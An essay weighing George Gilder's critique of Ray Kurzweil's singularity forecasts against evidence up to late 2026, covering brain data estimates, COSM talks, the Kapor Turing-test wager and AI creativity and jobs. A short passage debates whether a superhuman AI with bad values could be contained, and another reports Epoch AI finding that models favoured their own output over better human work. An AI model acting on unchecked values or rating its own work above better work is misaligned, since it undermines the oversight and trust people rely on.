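Near its end, the book lists six assumptions that it attributes to believers in machine minds. A review published by the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, gives their names, and Mind Matters' *Do Time and Space Mean the Same Thing to Humans* (2020) completes a series of articles explaining them:

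1. Modelling: the brain is a kind of computer, so a computer can model it.
2. Big data: enough data will supply the answers.
3. Binary reality: symbols in the computer are reliably linked to the things they stand for.
4. Ergodicity: the same inputs always produce the same outputs.
5. Locality: people's actions reflect only the physical forces acting directly on them.
6. Digital time: time is objective and advances in discrete steps.

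The reviewer takes Gilder to mean that a silicon mind is impossible if any one of these assumptions is false. Kurzweil certainly needs a version of the modelling assumption, which is more or less his thesis, but he can do without most of the others as Gilder words them. Gilder objects to locality on the grounds that people respond to things they remember or imagine, but if memories are physical records in the brain, they can act on a person here and now. As for digital time, weather forecasters already simulate continuous air in small time steps, and they shorten the steps when they need more precision.

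Ergodicity is the most interesting of the six, although Gilder's definition is unusual. Mathematicians normally call a process ergodic when its average over one long run matches the average over all possible runs. Repeated coin tosses qualify, even though the same toss can land either way. Gilder worries that machines learn from a past that the future may not resemble.

The worry applies more to Kurzweil's dates than to his belief in machine minds, because in setting the dates he assumes that a century-old pattern of accelerating returns will continue. Anyone who learns from experience makes assumptions of this kind. A 2023 article in Mind Matters, which credits Gilder with pointing out the importance of ergodicity, denies that innovation is ergodic in the sense AI requires. It then argues from the record of past inventions that human creativity will continue.

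### The brain and the internet in numbers

Gilder said in *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?*, a Mind Matters interview about *Gaming AI*, that a map of all the internet's connections had until recently taken about a zettabyte (10^21 bytes) of data. He said a map of one brain's connections takes about the same. He told The Christian Post, in *One human brain is as complex as the entire global internet*, that the brain figure came from a book from MIT and had struck him as an epiphany.

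The zettabyte is a reasonable figure for photographs of a brain. Researchers at Harvard and Google imaged one cubic millimetre of human cortex with an electron microscope. According to the Human Protein Atlas' *A single cubic millimeter of human brain has generated 1.4 petabytes* (2024), the sample held 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, the junctions between neurons. A petabyte is 10^15 bytes, and a brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres:

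- 1.4 × 10^15 bytes × 1.2 × 10^6 = 1.7 × 10^21 bytes, or 1.7 zettabytes

*A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives a similar estimate of about two million petabytes, or two zettabytes. But the total depends heavily on the resolution. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* gives only a fifth of a zettabyte, using cubes 18 nanometres wide at one byte each. Halving the width of the cubes would multiply the total by eight. Imaging a brain-sized piece of liver at the same resolution would produce just as much data, so the total is a poor measure of how densely a brain is connected.

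The list of connections is far smaller. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, allowed five bytes to identify each of the two neurons at a synapse and two bytes for each of the terminals where they meet, which makes 14 bytes per synapse. For 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, halved because every synapse joins two neurons, the sum is:

- ½ × 86 × 10^9 × 10^4 × 14 bytes = 6 × 10^15 bytes, or 6 petabytes

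A zettabyte is about 166,000 times as much. With the counts from Kurzweil's own estimate of the brain's capacity, 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each, Nowinski's method gives 0.7 petabytes. Researchers have already made a similar reduction for part of a fruit fly's brain, turning more than 20 terabytes of images into a 26-megabyte graph, according to *The evolution of Big Data in neuroscience and neurology*. At the 2023 price of $11 a terabyte, hard disks to store the human list would cost about $66,000.

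Gilder's figure for the internet has a similar problem. According to the Independent Institute's review, the zettabyte in *Gaming AI* is the amount of data on the internet in 2017, so he was comparing pictures of a brain with the contents of a network rather than its wiring. Comparing the number of connections in each would have strengthened his argument. If the internet had 20 billion devices with ten links each, it would have at most 2 × 10^11 links, and Nowinski's brain has about two thousand times as many.

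Gilder's claim that a wiring diagram doesn't explain a brain is better supported. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and 7,000 connections. Anthony Stretton, who had studied nematode nervous systems for four decades, told Gilder that in many ways he "knew" more about the worm's brain when he started. A list of connections leaves out their strengths and the chemicals that change how neurons behave. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) recommends keeping detailed images for early whole-brain reconstructions, because nobody yet knows which details matter. It estimates that a human brain would require between one and 100,000 petabytes of storage. Imaging is a bigger obstacle than storage. Nowinski cites an estimate that imaging a whole human brain by the method used on the fruit fly would take 17 million years, although newer X-ray techniques might reduce this to a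 few years.

All this makes uploading seem less likely, at least on Kurzweil's schedule. It matters much less for AI that doesn't copy a brain. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes AI research as "discovering new routes to intelligence", not re-creating human biology.

Gilder also cites the brain's power consumption, which he puts at 12 to 14 watts. He told Robinson that Kasparov had played chess on that much while IBM's computer used "essentially gigawatts" through cloud data centres. This is wrong about Deep Blue, which stood in two cabinets in 1997, before such data centres existed. In 2009, nine years before Gilder made the comparison, a chess program won a strong tournament in Buenos Aires while running on a mobile phone, which draws a few watts. The machine's power disadvantage in chess had therefore already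 disappeared.

For more demanding work, computers do use more energy than brains. Ordinary computers keep memory apart from the processor and spend much of their energy moving data between the two, which is one of Gilder's objections to them as models of the brain. If a machine with human abilities needed a gigawatt, its electricity would cost $50,000 an hour at five cents a kilowatt-hour, and hardly anyone would use it. That would end Kurzweil's hopes of cheap and abundant intelligence, but it wouldn't make the machine impossible.

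The brain's low power use can even count in Kurzweil's favour. If the mind is physical, the brain proves that matter can think on about 12 watts, and engineers have a great deal of room to improve their machines. The Independent Institute's reviewer, who is sympathetic to Gilder, accepts that if minds are the product of material forces, artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities) is possible, even if it isn't yet feasible. Gilder's "in principle" claim therefore depends on his rejection of materialism, and the brain's wattage doesn't support it.

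### Whether Kurzweil became more modest

In the same 2020 interview, Gilder said that Kurzweil's statements were "becoming increasingly modest". By Gilder's account, Kurzweil still expected the singularity but now said it would improve human beings instead of displacing them. Gilder suggested that the reason was commercial, since replacing people is neither a popular vision nor a good business plan for Google.

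The subtitles of Kurzweil's books give Gilder some support. They were "When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence" in 1999, "When Humans Transcend Biology" in 2005, and "When We Merge with AI" in 2024. Kurzweil's tone also became friendlier. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him promising that people will be funnier, sexier and better at music.

But Kurzweil's forecast included merging from the start. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that by 2099 human thinking would be merging with machine intelligence and that no clear distinction between humans and computers would remain. In 2005, *The Singularity Is Near* described the singularity as the culmination of that merger, in a world that would still be human. Kurzweil wrote both books before he joined Google, so the company's business plan cannot explain the idea, though it may have affected how much he emphasized it.

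Kurzweil's 2024 version of the singularity is arguably as ambitious as his earlier one. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects people to extend their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud, gaining millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. This is milder than predicting that people will be software, because the biological brain stays in use, at least at first. He also stresses that "singularity" is a metaphor and that exponential growth never becomes infinite, but he keeps his 2005 prediction that the singularity will arrive in 2045.

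## Kurzweil at COSM and how both men's forecasts have fared

Kurzweil had already defended these dates at COSM, the technology conference Gilder has led since 2019. He spoke there that year and in 2023. Mind Matters, a Discovery Institute site whose writers think he is wrong, reported on both talks and quoted him at length.

### The 2019 talk and the panel that followed

Kurzweil addressed the first COSM conference by video in October 2019. According to Mind Matters' *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil*, he said that machines were overtaking people at one skill after another, and that "Even the very best human is just another notch to pass." He expected computers to have common sense by 2029 and to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that people would connect the outer layer of their brains to computers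 in the cloud in the 2030s, and that the full merger of people and computers would come by 2045, a date he had given long before the conference.

Gilder asked Kurzweil, "How far are we from collecting everything that is in your brain?" Kurzweil answered that somebody would have to go inside the brain, which would become possible in the 2030s. Ten years after that, he said, the non-biological part of a person's thinking would be much better than the biological part. He had already collected everything his late father had written and loaded it into Talk to Books, a Google program that answers questions with passages from texts. He found the results "maybe more compelling than when he was alive". Mind Matters objected that a dead author can't correct a reader who misunderstands him. The objection is fair, since a program that retrieves passages from a man's papers preserves his writing but provides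 no evidence about whether his mind could continue in a machine.

A panel on "AI's Role in Unlocking Human Potential" then responded. According to Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?*, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, warned that "If we extrapolate exponentials, we can be exponentially wrong." For example, someone who expects computing power to double every year, when it doubles every two, will overestimate it by a factor of 32 after ten years. Etzioni also said that a program which taught itself chess in four hours had been structured to play chess, and asked what it had done since. This accurately described the game-playing systems Kurzweil used as evidence.

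George Montañez, a computer scientist at Harvey Mudd College, disputed the claim that AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without instruction, because people had defined what it was rewarded for. However, they hadn't specified how to win. His objection is about where a machine's goals come from, and a machine can be far better than people at reaching a goal they gave it.

Robert J. Marks, who directs the Discovery Institute's centre on AI, compared the singularity to the homunculus, the artificial human that alchemists hoped to make. He argued that nobody can upload something that no algorithm can calculate, and he thought consciousness probably can't be calculated. Of the three, only Marks argued that the singularity could never happen, and his argument assumes that the mind is more than computation.

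Gilder's report on the conference, published by COSM, doesn't mention Kurzweil. It opens with the investor Peter Thiel, who spoke for a human future and against "a machine singularity that chooses us and shunts us aside". It then covers a account by Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, of DeepMind's progress in predicting how proteins fold. Gilder wrote that "the unaided human level" was two or three proteins out of 40 and that DeepMind had reached 33. These figures seem garbled. In the 2018 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold made the best prediction for 25 of the 43 hardest proteins. The runner-up, which also used computers, made the best prediction for three.

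Gilder concluded that computers can explore "any deterministic regime" at enormous speed, but that the world and human minds are not deterministic. If protein folding counts as a deterministic regime, much of chemistry and medicine probably does too, which would give Kurzweil nearly all he needs for his argument about medicine.

### The 2023 talk

Kurzweil returned to COSM on 2 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Mind Matters' *At COSM '23, Futurist Ray Kurzweil Preaches the Gospel of Artificial Intelligence* reports that he repeated his dates of 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity. He added that by 2029 humanity would reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to life expectancy for every year that passes. People could still die in accidents, though he expected self-driving vehicles to cut crash deaths by 99%.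 He also expected that within decades everyone would live in what now counts as luxury.

Kurzweil wasn't worried about controlling AI because he thought people would build it from their own knowledge and values and could trust it as they trust the children they raise. In the question session, he conceded that AI makes mistakes partly because it learns from material made by people, who make mistakes. Casey Luskin, a geologist and lawyer at the Discovery Institute, replied in the Mind Matters article that people also do evil, so faithfully reflecting them does not make a machine safe.

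Luskin was right, and Kurzweil's comparison with children has another weakness. A child grows up to be one person among billions, whom others can restrain. Bad values would be much harder to contain in a machine that had "surpassed us in every way", as Kurzweil predicted would happen by 2029. Luskin also departed from most of the institute's earlier criticism of Kurzweil by granting, at least for the sake of argument, that the powerful machine will arrive and asking what it will do, as Bill Joy had in 2000.

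### Gilder's position in 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil was not on the programme for the next two conferences in Scottsdale, in November 2025 and November 2026, although COSM still listed him among its past keynote speakers. Both programmes still covered his subject. COSM's *2025 Speakers* lists a dinner discussion titled "Are Human Beings Machines?", in which Marks and the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor appeared with Michael Shermer, who runs the Skeptics Society. COSM's *2026 Agenda* lists sessions on whether human creativity is irreplaceable and on what makes a mind. It also lists Josh Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, on whether AI is heading for boom or bust.

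In his statement for the 2025 conference, Gilder was enthusiastic about AI hardware. He looked forward to replacing whole data centres with a single wafer of silicon, and contrasted "singularities on the horizons of mind" with a future of many minds, each with more power of its own. He asked whether people are ultimately matter or mind, and answered that "the vibes are shifting toward mind". His statement for 2026, which COSM called a "Reality Check", is harsher. In it he dismissed "small-minded logic machines" and contrasted them with human minds, which run on a dozen watts. Neither statement adds to the arguments in *Gaming AI*.

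Gilder (2026), in *Freedom and the Future*, reviews *How Progress Ends* by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who expects stagnation rather than a singularity. Gilder admires the book but thinks Frey is too gloomy about growth, because official statistics don't show how few hours people now have to work to buy most things. So he still agrees with Kurzweil that technology is rapidly making people richer, but he disagrees about the source of progress, which he thinks is individual genius.

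On AI, Gilder follows Frey in citing Moravec's paradox, that chess is easy for computers but hiking is hard. He also cites the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks. Gilder writes that language models grew ten-thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 while their ARC scores stayed close to zero, and that one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models scored about 5%.

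Those numbers were a good argument until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on the same test, eighteen months before the review appeared. Chollet and his colleagues have since made two harder versions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), quotes ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the second version. On the third, it scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Gilder could reply that solving puzzles is different from dealing with the real world, though he used the puzzles as evidence himself.

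### Human-level AI by 2029 and the Kapor wager

A Mind Matters preview of Kurzweil's 2019 talk cited an informal survey in which experts named the year when they thought the chance of artificial general intelligence would reach 50%. Kurzweil's answer, 2029, was the earliest, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest, 2200. In September 2026 Kurzweil still stood by his dates of 2029 and 2045, according to a Hungarian report, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. But he now speaks of multiplying human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, whereas *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him promising a billionfold.

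He has also bet on 2029. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, wagered that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of that year. The stake is $20,000, which goes to charity. Turing had left out details such as the length of the conversation, so the two men agreed their own, which appear in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*:

1. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews.
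2. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human.
3. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

Even a perfect imitator could easily fail this test, as could a human in its place. If the judges could not tell the computer from the people and ranked the four candidates at random, the computer would have a somewhat better than even chance of meeting the third condition, because two of the four always finish in the upper half and ties count in its favour. The rules require at least three such trials in a session but don't say how many the computer has to pass, and that could decide the bet.

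Chatbots have already passed easier versions of the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then pick the human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges there did no better than chance, with 17 of 36 final verdicts right, 16 wrong and three undecided.

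The 73% is less impressive than it looks. As *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out, a machine that judges could not tell from a person would win only half the time. A machine that wins more often has exploited judges' mistaken ideas about how people write in a short chat. Judges with two hours for each candidate would have a better chance of detecting it. Kurzweil himself rejected the claim that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test in 2014, and he posted a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

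Kurzweil still looks likely to win the wager. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 525 forecasters gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass the wager's test before 2030. Barnett (2020) opened the question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

Winning would not prove the larger forecast. Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI observes in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) that researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. Kurzweil treats passing it as a sign that a machine can do everything a person can, and he told the COSM audience in 2019 that a machine able to pass would be far beyond humans. AI abilities have turned out to be much more uneven than that. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects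 of its staff on any task. Graded against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people.

So human-level AI in Kurzweil's sense had not arrived by late 2026, but he has three years left. The gap Epoch measured is between strong models and skilled professionals, a comparison hardly anyone would have thought worth making in 2019. If the forecast fails, it will probably be off by a few years, a small error for a date he chose more than two decades ago.

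### Longer lives, nanobots and uploading

Kurzweil's forecast for longevity has held up worse. At COSM in 2023 he gave 2029 for escape velocity. His 2024 book said that "the most diligent and informed people" would reach it by around 2030. In interviews in 2026 he gave 2032, according to *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026). Each date was about six years away when he gave it, so the forecast has moved back as time passed and has gained no support from events.

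Other optimists are more cautious. Hopewell reports that Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for longer lives, gives even odds by the middle or late 2030s, and that the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050. S. Jay Olshansky, who studies ageing, thinks dramatic life extension is implausible this century. Kurzweil expects faster progress because he thinks simulated biology could produce in hours the evidence that clinical trials take years to gather. That could greatly speed up the search for drugs, but to learn whether a treatment lets people live to 110, researchers must either wait or trust a simulation that nobody has yet checked against people of that age. Kurzweil's 2024 wording makes the forecast even harder to test, because life expectancy is measured for populations and nobody publishes a figure for people who are diligent and informed.

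Kurzweil's nanotechnology forecasts are also behind schedule. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected nanotechnology in the 2020s to make almost any physical product from inexpensive raw materials. No such technology exists, and the nanobots that he hopes will link brains to the cloud in the 2030s depend on the same sort of engineering. He also called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading a human mind. That date is more than a decade away, but nobody has yet mapped all the connections in a human brain, let alone run a copy of one.

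### The 86% score

In his 2010 report *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and scored himself at 86%. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong, and the 86% counts the first two groups. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, instead asked volunteers to grade the book's forecasts for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the forecasts into 172 statements, and the volunteers rated fewer than half as true or weakly true. When he repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's forecasts for 2019, volunteers rated more than half plainly false.

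The scores differ because the graders disagreed about what counts as true, not because of Kurzweil's generous category of "essentially correct", without which he would still have scored 78%. He had predicted, for instance, that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Dictation software worked fairly well by then, but most people typed. A grader who checks whether the technology arrived will rate that forecast higher than one who checks whether the sentence is true.

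Both methods also give every prediction equal weight. A forecaster can gain many points for related predictions about portable computers and lose only one for being wrong by decades about something more important. A single percentage is therefore little help in judging Kurzweil's prediction for 2029. Hopewell more usefully observes that Kurzweil's successes cluster in computing, while he has tended to predict advances in biology and medicine too early. The record since 2019 fits that pattern.

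### Gilder on generality, creativity and jobs

Gilder makes fewer dated predictions than Kurzweil, so he is harder to prove wrong. But in 2020 he said that AI was specific to its application, could not be creative and threatened no jobs. All three claims can be compared with the situation in 2026.

He was wrong about generality. In 2020 his description fitted the best-known systems, because a program that played Go could do nothing else. The leading models of 2026 write software, prove theorems and hold conversations in dozens of languages. Nobody built GPT-4.5 for Turing tests, and the experimenters only had to give it written instructions. Like people, models are still better at some things than at others, as Epoch's results show.

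Creativity is harder to judge, because Gilder could always say that whatever a machine produces is not truly creative. But his review of Frey offers a measure in the phrase "surprising anomalies rather than … voluminous averages". Mathematics now has examples of such anomalies. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that a computer can check. The conjecture, which dates from 2002, implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as solving the most difficult problems exactly. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November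 and was also found with AI.

A solution that an expert on the problem finds completely new is a surprise by any ordinary standard. Gilder's best reply would be that mathematics, like Go, uses symbols that need not match anything outside it, and that people chose which problems to attack. This would limit his claim to creativity in the physical world and in business, where the evidence supports him more. On Epoch's research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. But he had said machines could not be creative at all, and a new construction in a proof is enough to refute that.

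The evidence on jobs is not yet conclusive. Axios, in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), reported that a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and AI was only a possible cause, according to the study. That explanation is plausible, but the estimate depends on how far the old trend would have continued, and the decline began when chatbots were only a few months old and could replace few workers.

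Over the same period the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, so total employment rose by about 3.7 million. The American figures so far are consistent with Gilder's claim if he meant that AI would not reduce total employment. He was probably wrong if he meant that it threatened nobody's job, though a missed trend is not enough evidence to show how many jobs AI has eliminated.
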